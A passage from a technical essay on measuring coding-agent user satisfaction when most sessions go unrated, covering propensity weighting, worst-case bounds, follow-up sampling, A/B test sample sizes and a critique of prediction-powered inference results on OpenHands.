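(0.6 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.51

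In training, the uncopied answer then counts as roughly half liked and half disliked. The models improve their predictions and repeat the calculation.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. But the number of copies depends only on the product of the liking and activity rates. Rates of 0.6 and 0.3 produce as many copies as rates of 0.9 and 0.2, so the method relies on assumptions built into the two models to distinguish them. The method also assumes that every copy means approval, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users can misclick. In a coding tool, edits accepted automatically under a standing permission would violate this assumption far more often than misclicks do.

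They tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which every answer already has a label from a human or a model. They hid most of the labels by simulation, then measured how much of the variation in the true labels each method could predict:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| IPS | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| Doubly robust | 10% | 23% | 50% |
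| ImplicitRM | 31% | 52% | 79% |

The basic doubly robust method did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets, and IPS did worse on one. This isn't a fair test of how these methods would handle star ratings, because they had to treat uncopied answers as disliked, whereas a star rating can be negative. More elaborate versions of both methods did better. ImplicitRM's advantage was greatest when few users who liked an answer acted on it, and smaller when nine in ten did.

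*CausalRM*, by an overlapping group, also deals with ratings that are wrong. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, weight each piece of feedback by one over its propensity, as in IPS. They also replace the usual training loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, with one that allows for errors in the feedback. The effect of such errors is easiest to see for a thumb. Let q be the share of satisfied users, f₋ the chance that a satisfied user leaves a thumbs down, and f₊ the chance that a dissatisfied user leaves a thumbs up. The share of positive ratings, p, is then

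p = (1 − f₋ − f₊) · q + f₊

so that

q = (p − f₊) / (1 − f₋ − f₊)

If 64 percent of users are satisfied, f₋ is 5 percent and f₊ is 20 percent, then 68 percent of ratings are positive, and the second formula recovers the 64 percent. If the company swaps the two error rates, the formula gives 84 percent.

These error rates raise the same problem as the propensities. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that noisy feedback alone generally can't identify the error rates, especially when they differ from case to case, so it adds a small set of reliable labels from expert audits or from asking several people. Experts could audit an agent's code this way, but that would measure whether the code is good. To find out whether the user who rated it was satisfied, a company would have to ask that user again.

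Language models trained with CausalRM's scores reportedly improved by 49.2 percent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 percent on HarmBench, two safety tests. CausalRM's reward-model tests use the same three datasets as ImplicitRM's. Those datasets have a label for every answer and no record of users who chose not to respond, so the missing feedback was presumably simulated here too. The gains therefore show that the correction can help when responses follow a pattern the researchers chose, but not that real users follow that pattern.

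*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users of commercial chatbots. Users often left the chatbot's clarifying questions unrated and rated the final answer instead. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Propensity weights could correct for some of this if the log recorded the kind of reply. But the developers didn't know how satisfied non-raters were, so their data can't be used to check whether a correction would have worked.

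### Why sessions are harder than songs

On LaunchCast, each song had many listeners, and each listener heard many songs. Marlin and colleagues' training data contained about 218,000 ratings of 1,000 songs by 10,000 users, or roughly 22 per user and 218 per song. Most user-song pairs had no rating, but researchers could still see which users rated many songs or few, and which songs drew the most ratings.

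Propensity models for recommenders make use of this. The one that Schnabel and colleagues describe has the form

π = σ(w · X + β_item + γ_user)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The term w · X covers recorded facts, β_item is higher for items that attract ratings, and γ_user is higher for people who rate often.

A coding session has no equivalent of the per-item term β_item, because it happens once, with one user. A model with a separate term for every session could fit the data perfectly by giving rated sessions a propensity of 1 and all others a propensity of 0. Every rated session would then have a weight of 1, so the correction would have no effect.

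The user term is hardly more useful. OpenHands users averaged two or three sessions each, and about fourteen in fifteen never rated any. If someone has two sessions and no ratings, we can't tell whether they never rate or just didn't rate those two. Only the recorded facts remain, and in OpenHands these differed little between rated and unrated sessions, apart from the number of messages.

A company could try to recreate items by grouping similar sessions, much as Morandi and Viswanathan grouped answers by topic. Their method left almost half of the answers without a topic, and they dropped those from the analysis. Coding sessions might be even harder to group, since one request to "fix the login bug" can involve a missing comma and another a week of work. Narrower groups make it more plausible that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a group respond equally often, but leave fewer ratings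 in each. Some of the seven task types in the OpenHands comparison already had as few as 35 ratings for a model.

Yahoo's ratings of randomly chosen songs are the hardest part to copy. Yahoo could play a listener 30 seconds of an unfamiliar song and ask for a rating, but a coding-agent company can't show a developer an excerpt of someone else's session and learn how satisfied they would have been after doing the work themselves. The company can randomly choose which sessions show a rating prompt, but users still decide whether to answer.

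Every developer who leaves no rating has still used the agent and has some opinion of it. This gives sessions an advantage over songs, because a listener who hasn't rated a song may never have heard it, so there may be no opinion to recover. The company also often has a full record of the session and may be able to infer part of the developer's opinion from it.

Weighting is safest for the part of the propensity that the company controls. Suppose one employer sets the survey rate in Claude Code to 0.05 and everyone else has the default of 0.005. That employer's developers will see the survey ten times as often and will probably be heavily over-represented in the ratings. Giving each of their ratings a tenth of the weight corrects exactly for this difference, without any assumption about satisfaction, because the settings record both rates.

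## What can be concluded when the reasons for silence are unknown?

The corrections borrowed from recommender systems use an assumption about why users stay silent to turn incomplete ratings into a single average. A more cautious approach is to work out every average consistent with the data. Economists call this partial identification, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces its formal study to a 1989 paper on missing survey answers.

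### Worst-case bounds

Let r be the response rate as a share of all sessions, ȳ the average of the ratings that arrived, and s the average that silent users would have given. The average over all sessions is

θ = r · ȳ + (1 − r) · s

The company knows r and ȳ. It knows nothing about s except that it must lie between 1 and 5, because the scale does. Putting in those two extremes gives the worst-case bounds. For OpenHands, where about 5 percent of sessions have a rating and the average is 4.07, they are

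lowest: 0.05 × 4.07 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 1.15

highest: 0.05 × 4.07 + 0.95 × 5 ≈ 4.95

The range covers 95 percent of the scale, which is the share of sessions without a rating. If OpenHands collected ten times as many sessions at the same response rate, the range would be just as wide, because 95 percent of sessions would still have no rating.

Nobody believes that every silent user would have given one star. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954 but later dismissed the resulting ranges as too wide to be useful. A range of 1.15 to 4.95 is useless for judging an agent, but it shows that anyone who reports 4.07 as the average for all users is relying almost entirely on an assumption about the silent ones.

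### Adding assumptions one at a time

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. For OpenHands, the report could look like this:

| Assumption about silent users' average | Average over all sessions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.15 to 4.95 |
| Within one star of the raters' average | 3.12 to 4.95 |
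| Within half a star of it | 3.60 to 4.55 |
| Up to one star below it, and never above | 3.12 to 4.07 |
| Equal to it | 4.07 |

The one-star assumption raises the lower end by almost two stars but barely affects the upper end, because the raters' average is less than a star from the top of the scale.

Stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The last row is the least credible, and a company relies on it whenever it publishes its raw average.

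Even a one-star limit on the gap between raters and non-raters may be too small. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) examines a mail survey about the 2020 US election, for which official turnout figures exist. About 86 percent of the people who answered had voted, compared with 42 percent of those who didn't answer. A gap covering the same share of the range on a five-star scale would be about 1.75 stars. This is probably an extreme case, because voters may be unusually willing to fill in a survey about voting.

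The formula also shows why a modest rise in the response rate helps so little. The error in the raw average is

ȳ − θ = (1 − r) · (ȳ − s)

*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), a paper on surveys inside software products, concludes from this relationship that results are more vulnerable when the response rate is low or when silent users differ more from those who respond. At low response rates, the difference between the groups matters far more than the rate itself, because doubling the rate from 5 to 10 percent only lowers the multiplier from 0.95 to 0.90.

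### Sensitivity analysis

Instead of choosing one assumption, a company can vary it and report where its conclusion changes. Take a thumbs rating, and let k be the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users. Then

(satisfied / dissatisfied users) = k · (positive / negative ratings)

Suppose 80 percent of ratings are positive, so positive ratings outnumber negative ones by four to one.

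| Who answers more often | k | Share of all users who are satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users, four times as often | 0.25 | 50% |
| Satisfied users, twice as often | 0.5 | 67% |
| Neither | 1 | 80% |
| Dissatisfied users, twice as often | 2 | 89% |
| Dissatisfied users, four times as often | 4 | 94% |

The company can now report that most of its users are satisfied unless satisfied users answer more than four times as often as dissatisfied ones, and readers can judge how likely that is. On eBay, satisfied buyers were almost fifty times as likely to leave a rating as mildly dissatisfied ones, so a ratio above four can't be ruled out, although developers have fewer reasons to stay silent than eBay buyers do.

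The same calculation makes the worst case easier to judge. With a 5 percent response rate, the worst-case bounds on the share of satisfied users are 4 and 99 percent. The true share equals the lower bound only if every satisfied user answered and about one in a hundred dissatisfied users did.

Ratings can rank two agents correctly even when satisfied and dissatisfied users answer at very different rates. Let k be how often dissatisfied users answer relative to satisfied ones. If agent A gets 80 percent positive ratings and agent B gets 75, A has the larger share of satisfied users whatever k is, provided it is the same for both agents. The order reverses if k is more than a third higher for B. For example, if A's dissatisfied users answer as often as its satisfied ones, and B's answer 1.5 times as often, then 80 percent of A's users are satisfied and 82 percent of B's. This could easily happen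 if A's dissatisfied users close the program before the prompt appears, while B's stay long enough to complain.

Baumann and colleagues use a sensitivity analysis for a harder problem in SWE-chat, where nobody knows how many abandoned sessions are missing. Let a be the share of all sessions that developers abandoned, and give each of them a success score of zero:

average success = (1 − a) · 73.2

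| Share of sessions abandoned | Average success score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

If abandoned sessions scored zero, the average would fall below 50 once they made up about 32 percent of all sessions. Zero is a harsh assumption, since even the 50 worst sessions in the dataset scored between 2 and 15. If abandoned sessions averaged 30 points and made up 20 percent of the total, the average would fall only to about 65. The calculation can't show what share of sessions was abandoned, but a logging tool could measure it by counting every session started, without storing the contents.

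### Designs that supply the missing information

A company that controls its own product can collect data about the users who usually stay silent, which is better than varying assumptions about them.

| Design | Assumption | Main cost | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the prompt in randomly chosen sessions | The software follows the draw | Fewer ratings | The average among users who answer when asked |
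| Offer rewards or reminders to random users | They change who answers, but not the agent's work or the rating a user would give | Payments and annoyed users | Whether answering is selective, and the average of the extra raters |
| Follow up a random sample of silent users | Users give the rating they would have given at the time | Staff time and payments for each person | The average of silent users, apart from those who still don't answer |
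| Have experts review random transcripts | Experts share a standard, and the transcript shows enough to apply it | Expert hours and access to private code | The quality of the work as experts judge it |

Showing the prompt in randomly chosen sessions solves only part of the problem, because users can still ignore it. Suppose a company shows the prompt in one session out of 200, and 10 percent of the users who see it answer. The company then has ratings for one session in 2,000. Because the sessions were chosen at random, the worst-case range for the overall average only has to allow for the 90 percent of users who saw the prompt and ignored it. If the collected ratings average 4.07 on a 1-to-5 scale, that range is 1.31 to 4.91.

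Showing the prompt at random can't narrow the range further, because users who see it still choose whether to answer. But it is useful because it gives the company an unbiased list of silent sessions to sample for follow-up.

### Rewards and reminders

Suppose a company offers a randomly chosen half of its users a small credit for rating a session. Without the offer, 5 percent answer, with an average of 4.07. With it, 10 percent answer, with an average of 3.80. If everyone who would answer for nothing would also answer for the credit, the extra raters' average is

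(0.10 × 3.80 − 0.05 × 4.07) / (0.10 − 0.05) ≈ 3.53

The company now knows that answering is selective, because two randomly formed groups should otherwise give the same average. The true average must also lie within both groups' worst-case ranges, but this only places it between 1.28 and 4.88.

Users who stay silent even when offered the credit may differ from those it persuaded. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults and gave randomly chosen groups different chances, from zero to 10 percent, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. It could then use official records to look up the employment of everyone invited, whether or not they had answered.

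Better chances of a prize raised participation from 46 to 52 percent but made the survey's employment figure less accurate. In the whole population, 57 percent had been employed before the lockdown, compared with about 63 percent of participants who had no chance of a prize and about 68 percent of those with the best chances.

Dutz and colleagues then tried to recover the truth from the survey answers alone:

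| Method | Estimated employment before the lockdown |
|---|---|
| Official records | 57% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Worst-case bounds narrowed by the random rewards | 34% to 83% |
| Straight-line projection from willing to unwilling people | 77% |
| Standard selection model with normally distributed influences | 83% |

Only the two methods in the table that gave very wide ranges included the true value. Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status didn't solve the problem, and it sometimes increased the error.

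The projections failed because there seem to have been two kinds of people who didn't respond. Some saw the invitation and declined, and the prize drew in people like them, who were more often employed. Others didn't notice the invitation until a reminder arrived, and they were less often employed than earlier participants. A model that treated the two groups separately gave more accurate estimates with narrower ranges.

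Developers could differ in the same way. A busy developer who dismisses the stars might respond to a credit, while one who has moved to another window might need a reminder. Claude Code's survey counts "Dismiss" as a response, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, so the survey's records can partly separate users who declined from users who never reacted.

Reminders may work better than rewards for raising a very low response rate. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of academic researchers, combining rewards with reminders raised completion only from about 1.9 to 4.5 percent, and most of the increase came from the reminders.

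Users who answer only after a reminder may not resemble those who never answer. In the election survey, 88 percent of people who answered the first mailing had voted, as had 82 percent of those who answered the second. Assuming that people who never answered voted at the same rate as the second group gives a turnout of 84 percent, but the true figure was 66.4 percent.

Li and colleagues did much better by assuming that voting had the same effect on people's willingness to answer at both mailings. Their estimate was 66.5 percent, with an interval of 55 to 78. Researchers can't test this assumption with the survey data, and a company has no official count of satisfied users to check its own result against. The assumption seems less plausible for coding agents, because a developer's opinion can change if a bug turns up between two requests for a rating.

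Companies that send reminders should at least record when they sent each one and who answered. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) shows that such a history can help correct for nonresponse. It also shows that randomly varying the total number of requests per person isn't enough if willingness to answer depends on time.

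### Following up 200 silent sessions

A company can learn more by following up intensively with a small random sample of silent users. Jerzy Neyman introduced this design, called double sampling, in 1938, and Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz applied it to survey nonresponse in 1946. They assumed that the follow-up reached everyone in the sample. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues drop that assumption in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) and use worst-case values for people who don't answer the follow-up either.

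Suppose a company draws 200 silent sessions at random and contacts their users by email and then by phone. It reaches 60 percent, or 120 users, and they give an average of 3.6 stars. The other 80 could have given anything from one star to five, so the average for all silent users lies between

0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.56

and

0.6 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.16

Because the 200 were a random sample, this range applies to the whole silent 95 percent. Adding the original ratings gives a range for all sessions:

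lowest: 0.05 × 4.07 + 0.95 × 2.56 ≈ 2.64

highest: 0.05 × 4.07 + 0.95 × 4.16 ≈ 4.16

| Data and assumption | Average over all sessions | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings, no assumption | 1.15 to 4.95 | 3.80 |
| Original ratings, silent users within one star of raters | 3.12 to 4.95 | 1.83 |
| With follow-up, nothing assumed about the 80 unreached users | 2.64 to 4.16 | 1.52 |
| With follow-up, unreached users within one star of those reached | 3.24 to 4.00 | 0.76 |

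The 120 extra answers narrow the range more than the one-star assumption did. In the last row, even the highest possible average is below the raw 4.07. These figures leave out sampling error. With only 200 sessions, including it would widen the range in the third row to about 2.4 to 4.3, and the range in the last row would then include 4.07.

If f is the share of the follow-up sample that the company reaches, the width of the range is

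4 · (1 − r) · (1 − f)

Sample size doesn't appear in this formula. Following up 2,000 sessions and reaching 60 percent would reduce the sampling error but leave the width at 1.52, while reaching 90 percent of the original 200 would cut it to 0.38. The money is therefore better spent on phoning unreached users a third time than on adding sessions to the sample.

Coppock and colleagues tried the method on an online experiment about how a news article affected people's view of political polarisation. Of 1,980 participants, 536 didn't complete the second survey, and the worst-case range for the article's effect, measured on a scale from 0 to 6, was −1.54 to 1.71. The researchers then offered $4, instead of the original $1, to 100 of the 536 chosen at random, and 72 answered. The range shrank to −0.34 to 0.57, which still includes zero, so the article may have had no effect. The participants had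 signed up for paid surveys, so developers who ignored a pop-up would probably be harder to reach.

The method also assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given originally, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. This assumption can fail if the company asks in a different way, if the payment changes the answer, or if too much time has passed. For example, a developer may be more polite to a caller than on a rating form, may feel grateful for the payment, or may have found a bug since the session ended. A company could estimate the combined effect by calling a random sample of users who did rate and comparing each user's two answers.

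### Expert review of random transcripts

Experts can judge a session whether or not its user left a rating. Their average score on 200 randomly chosen transcripts estimates the quality of all sessions, and the only sources of error are sampling and the experts' own mistakes. At an hour per transcript, the review would take one person five weeks.

Their scores don't replace the missing ratings, because an expert may admire code that the user found useless. A company could use sessions with both an expert score and a rating to predict how silent users would have rated, but that again assumes that raters and silent users feel the same about sessions with the same score. The company can compare the expert scores of rated and silent sessions without this assumption. If the silent sessions score much worse, it has good evidence that its ratings underrepresent bad work.

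### Consent and privacy

Users can refuse all of this, and their refusals aren't random. After a Claude Code survey, Anthropic receives the transcript only if the user agrees to a separate request. Because this request follows the rating prompt, the resulting transcripts aren't a random sample of silent sessions. Users can also permanently dismiss the request, and it doesn't appear in organisations that have a zero-data-retention agreement or have disabled product feedback.

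A user who agrees uploads source code and file contents with only known patterns of keys and access tokens removed. Many developers have no authority to share an employer's code, even if they want to help. Baumann and colleagues avoided this problem by using only public repositories, and they protected the people in the dataset by removing names, email addresses and credentials before releasing it. Their dataset therefore contains no private company code.

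Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default, so if a company waits two months to see how the code performed, the user may no longer have the transcript to share.

Turning off telemetry in Claude Code also turns off the survey. A company may then have neither a rating nor a reliable count of the sessions it is missing. SWE-chat has the same problem with abandoned sessions.

Double sampling can handle refusals as long as the company keeps the users who refuse in the sample. A user who has asked not to be contacted counts as unreached, and their rating could be anything from one to five. Replacing that user with someone more willing to answer would make the range of possible results look narrower, but it would bring back the selective answering that the follow-up was meant to remove.

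## How many ratings does it take to tell two agents apart?

A company can run an A/B test to find out whether a new version of an agent satisfies users better than the old one. It randomly assigns each new session, or each user, to one of the two versions and compares the average ratings. Apart from chance differences, the two groups, or arms, differ only in the agent they use. With few ratings, chance alone can produce a large difference between their averages.

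### Detecting a fifth of a star

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of ratings each arm needs:

n = 2σ² · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the true difference between the two averages. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent of tests between agents with equal averages. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning it detects a true difference of δ four times out of five.

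OpenHands ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 stars. Detecting a difference of 0.2 stars therefore takes 16 × 1.44 / 0.04 = 576 ratings per arm. If 5 percent of sessions yield a rating, that means 11,520 sessions per arm.

| True difference in stars | Ratings per arm | Sessions per arm at a 5% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 144 | 2,880 |
| 0.2 | 576 | 11,520 |
| 0.1 | 2,304 | 46,080 |
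| 0.05 | 9,216 | 184,320 |

The 1,747 ratings from OpenHands would have been enough for one test to detect a difference of 0.2 stars. Chen and colleagues instead ran four tests, each for two to three weeks, and aimed for at least 150 ratings per arm. With 150 ratings per arm, a test has 80 percent power only if the true difference is at least about 0.39 stars, and an observed difference is statistically significant only above about 0.27 stars. If the new agent is 0.2 stars better, any statistically significant improvement in a test of that size will therefore overstate the true one by at least a third.

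### Several ratings from one user

The formula assumes that every rating is independent of the others, which isn't true of several ratings from one person. If the company assigns whole users to an arm, and each of them gives m ratings, it has to multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) · c

where c is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between users. With four ratings per user and c = 0.4, the factor is 2.2, and the 576 ratings become about 1,270.

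Zhou and colleagues give an example where users have 4.2 sessions on average. The ordinary formula gives 1,440 sessions per arm, but the correct number is 3,986. When they applied their method to real tests, one that had been planned for a week using the ordinary formula turned out to need four weeks. The underestimate could be worse for ratings if a few people supply many of them, as seems to have happened on OpenHands. One strict user with a dozen ratings can noticeably lower the average of an arm with 150 ratings.

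OpenHands avoided most of this problem by assigning each conversation separately, which let the same user try both versions. A strict user then lowers both averages by about the same amount, and the ordinary formula is roughly right. But one version can affect the other's ratings. A developer who wastes an hour on version A may rate version B more harshly the next morning, or may not come back to try it.

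### When selection bias cancels, and when it doesn't

Random assignment makes the users in the two arms alike, but the agent can influence which of them answer, so the users who answer can differ between arms. Subtracting one arm's average rating from the other's may therefore not remove the bias, as the following example shows.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
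| Satisfied users | 70% | 65% |
| Response rate of satisfied users | 4% | 6% |
| Response rate of dissatisfied users | 8% | 6% |
| Positive ratings | 280 | 390 |
| Negative ratings | 240 | 210 |
| Observed satisfaction | 54% | 65% |

Agent A is 5 points better but appears 11 points worse. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.0001 for the apparent difference, so the wrong conclusion would look convincing.

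If θ is the true average in an arm, π the propensity and Y the rating, the observed difference is

θ_A − θ_B + (b_A − b_B), where b = Cov(π, Y) / E[π]

In the example, b is −16 points for A and zero for B. The bias cancels only if b is the same in both arms, which happens if answering is unrelated to satisfaction or if the two agents affect users in the same way. A significant difference in ratings is therefore good evidence that the agents affect users differently, but the effect may be on which users answer rather than on how satisfied they are.

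As the earlier sensitivity analysis showed, the better agent still gets the higher thumbs score if the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users' response rates is the same for both agents, but the measured gap can be wrong. If satisfied users of both agents responded four times as often as dissatisfied ones, A and B would score 90 and 88 percent. The 5-point gap would shrink to about 2 points, and the company would need more than twice as many ratings to detect it.

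With star ratings, uneven response rates can even reverse the order of two agents. Suppose every user of agent A would give four stars, while half of agent B's users would give five and half would give two, for an average of 3.5. If users who would give five stars respond 6 percent of the time and everyone else responds 2 percent of the time, B's observed average is 4.25 and A's is 4.0. This happens because B has more users who would give five stars, even though users who would give the same rating respond at the same rate for both agents.

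Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated A/B tests with optional surveys at Google. Satisfaction was the same in both arms, but 15 percent of users answered in one and 9 percent in the other, and the raw scores differed by 7 points. Whether a user answered depended only on facts that an analyst could record, so corrections should have worked well. One correction, which predicts the missing answers from those facts, removed almost all the bias on average, but it added so much random error that its typical error in a test with 10,000 users was still 6 points. When the analyst had only distorted versions of the facts, the correction's typical error rose to 10 points, which was worse than making no correction.

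A company can at least compare response rates between the arms. In the example, A's overall rate is 5.2 percent and B's is 6 percent, a gap that warns the comparison may be unfair. But equal rates wouldn't prove the comparison fair. If 5 percent of A's satisfied users and 8.3 percent of its dissatisfied users responded, both agents would have a 6 percent response rate, but A would still appear worse, with 58 percent of its respondents satisfied.

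In the OpenHands test, GPT-5's users may have rated their sessions less often than Claude Sonnet 4's users, which would be a warning that the average ratings could mislead. Chen and colleagues report the share of rated sessions with each kind of failure to four decimal places, and only certain session counts can produce those shares. The shares fit 231 rated sessions with Claude Sonnet 4 and 133 with GPT-5, which is below the stated minimum of 150. If the test divided sessions evenly, GPT-5's users rated little more than half as often. GPT-5's true average is even lower than its measured average if the missing raters were mostly people who gave up in frustration, but higher if they were mostly people who finished quickly and saw fewer rating prompts.

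### Adding predicted ratings to an A/B test

Since ratings are scarce and logs are plentiful, Chen and colleagues used the logs to make their tests more precise. Their method, PULSE, combines the ratings with the predictions of their 15-feature model, using prediction-powered inference (PPI), a technique from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For each arm, with n rated and N unrated sessions, the estimated average is

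μ̂ = (average of the n ratings) + λ · (average prediction for the N unrated sessions − average prediction for the n rated sessions)

Suppose the ratings average 4.07, and the model predicts an average of 4.00 for the rated sessions and 3.90 for the unrated ones. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.07 + (3.90 − 4.00) = 3.97. Equivalently, the model's predictions were 0.07 too low on average for the rated sessions, so we add 0.07 to its average of 3.90 for the unrated ones.

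The estimate is more precise because the formula corrects for chance in which sessions were rated. If the rated sessions happen to include unusually many easy tasks, the model predicts high ratings for them, and the formula lowers the average accordingly. *PPI++* (2023) added the weight λ, which controls how much the predictions affect the estimate. When λ is zero, the estimate is just the average rating, and the best value of λ rises as the predictions improve.

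PPI can correct for a model that is consistently too harsh or too generous, but only if rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution. Otherwise, the model's error on rated sessions doesn't reliably indicate its error on unrated ones. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this with data on house prices, making the most expensive fifth of cases ten times as likely to have a known price. Every version of PPI they tried gave biased results.

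Users who answer because of how satisfied they are cause the same problem. Let ρ be the correlation between predictions and ratings. If answering depends only on satisfaction, PPI closes only this share of the gap between raters and non-raters:

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

The best OpenHands model had a correlation of 0.29, and there were about 20 unrated sessions per rated session, so the share is 8 percent. In the example with the reversed order, PPI would raise agent A's score from 54 to about 55 percent, and B would still appear ten points better.

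### Four experiments on OpenHands

Two of the tests compared language models. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the first of these had ended, so GPT-5 was never compared directly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another test had the agent plan complex tasks by writing a list of steps at the start, showing it to the user and updating it as the work progressed. OpenHands summarises the older part of a long conversation to save space, and in the last test Chen and colleagues compared doing this after 80 steps with doing it after 120. In simulations, summarising after 80 steps saved about half a cent per step.

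The table gives the change in average ratings in percent, with 95 percent intervals.

| Change | Ratings alone | With PPI | Reported cut in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
| No visible plan to visible plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) | 65% |
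| Memory setting | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) | 5.5% |

PPI made the intervals 39.5 percent narrower on average and turned two inconclusive results into significant ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model affects satisfaction more than the design of the software around it. The ratings alone don't support that ranking, because the visible plan had a larger estimated effect than the switch between Claude models, and all four intervals are wide.

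They also conclude that the cheaper memory setting saves money without making users less satisfied. But a result that isn't significant doesn't show there was no effect. They label the 120-step setting as the treatment in one table, so it's unclear which setting the positive difference favours. If it favours 120 steps, the cheaper setting could reduce ratings by as much as 13 percent.

### Why the intervals shrank so much

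A model with a correlation of 0.29 can't make intervals 39.5 percent narrower. According to a formula in Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, the width of the PPI interval, as a fraction of the width from ratings alone, is

√(1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)) = √(1 − 0.0841 / 1.05) ≈ 0.96

The intervals should therefore have become about 4 percent narrower, the same gain as collecting 9 percent more ratings. Narrowing them by 39.5 percent would require a correlation of about 0.82, and narrowing them by 65 percent, as in the planning test, would require 0.96.

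The most likely explanation is that the model predicted ratings for the same sessions it was trained on. The tests used a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can nearly memorise its training data. Its predictions for those sessions would then almost match the real ratings, making the model appear highly accurate in the PPI calculation.

The session counts support this explanation. The proportions in Chen and colleagues' tables are consistent with 542 and 731 rated sessions in the test of the two Claude models, and 231 and 243 in the planning test. These add up to exactly 1,747, the number of rated sessions in the training dataset they describe. The GPT-5 test uses the same 231 Claude sessions as the planning test, but its 133 GPT-5 sessions and all 125 sessions from the memory test appear not to be included in the 1,747.

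If the random forest had memorised its training data, the intervals should have shrunk most where both arms were in that data and hardly at all where neither was. The reported cuts follow this pattern:

| Test | Arms apparently in the training data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | Both | 4% | 18% | 61.5% |
| Visible plan | Both | 4% | 51% | 65% |
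| GPT-5 | Claude arm only | 5.5% | 7% | 26% |
| Memory setting | Neither | 3% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Expected from the reported correlation | | 3% | 3.5% | 4% |

Logistic regression is too simple to memorise ratings from 15 features, and its gains are close to the expected 3 percent in every test. The GPT-5 result also fits. If PPI reduced the Claude arm's error as much as it did in the test of the two Claude models, and reduced the GPT-5 arm's error only by the expected amount, the interval for the difference would be 25 to 27 percent narrower, which matches the reported 26 percent.

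Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the gains vary because the model explains some tests' sessions better than others. But the two tests with the largest gains seem to make up the whole dataset on which the correlation was only 0.29. A difference in sample size cannot explain the gains either. The ratings-only results use just 150 ratings per arm, but logistic regression would have benefited equally from any difference.

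This evidence is strong but circumstantial. Chen and colleagues say they used cross-validation for their accuracy figures, so each model predicted only sessions held back from its training. They don't say whether they also used held-back predictions in the A/B tests.

Such reuse can make the intervals much too narrow. Song and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 house prices, then used half of them again for PPI. Most of the resulting 90 percent intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been, and only about half of the intervals contained the true value. With held-back predictions, about 90 percent did.

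If the true gain on OpenHands is about 4 percent, the intervals from ratings alone are more reliable, and only the one for GPT-5 clearly excludes zero. The benefit of showing users a plan, which PPI put at 1 to 5 percent, could be zero or could exceed 10 percent. For the two Claude models, a simpler way to gain precision is to use all 1,273 ratings instead of 300, which would cut the width of the interval by about half without any predictions.

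### Predicting without memorising

A company can train a model on its ratings and still get valid intervals by dividing the rated sessions into, say, five groups. It trains a model on four groups, predicts the ratings in the fifth, and repeats this until every rated session has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its rating. For each unrated session, it averages the predictions of all five models. *CollabEval* (2026) uses this method to compare language models. In tests in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the method gave better results than setting aside half of the labelled data for training, but labels alone gave the most stable intervals when the predictions carried no information. Song and colleagues found that with a weak model the intervals could be wider than those from labels alone.

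Sessions by the same user should stay in the same group. Otherwise the model can learn a person's habits from one session and appear more accurate than it is on another. The usual PPI intervals also assume independent cases. Broska and Howes found that, in an application to television news where related images came in clusters, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 60 percent of the time. Their corrected version allows one user to have both rated and unrated sessions, but it still assumes that whether a session gets a rating doesn't depend on what the rating would be.

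Another way to avoid memorising is to use a predictor that has never seen the ratings. Chen and colleagues gave three language models the full record of each session and asked them how satisfied the user was.

| Predictor | Correlation with ratings | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
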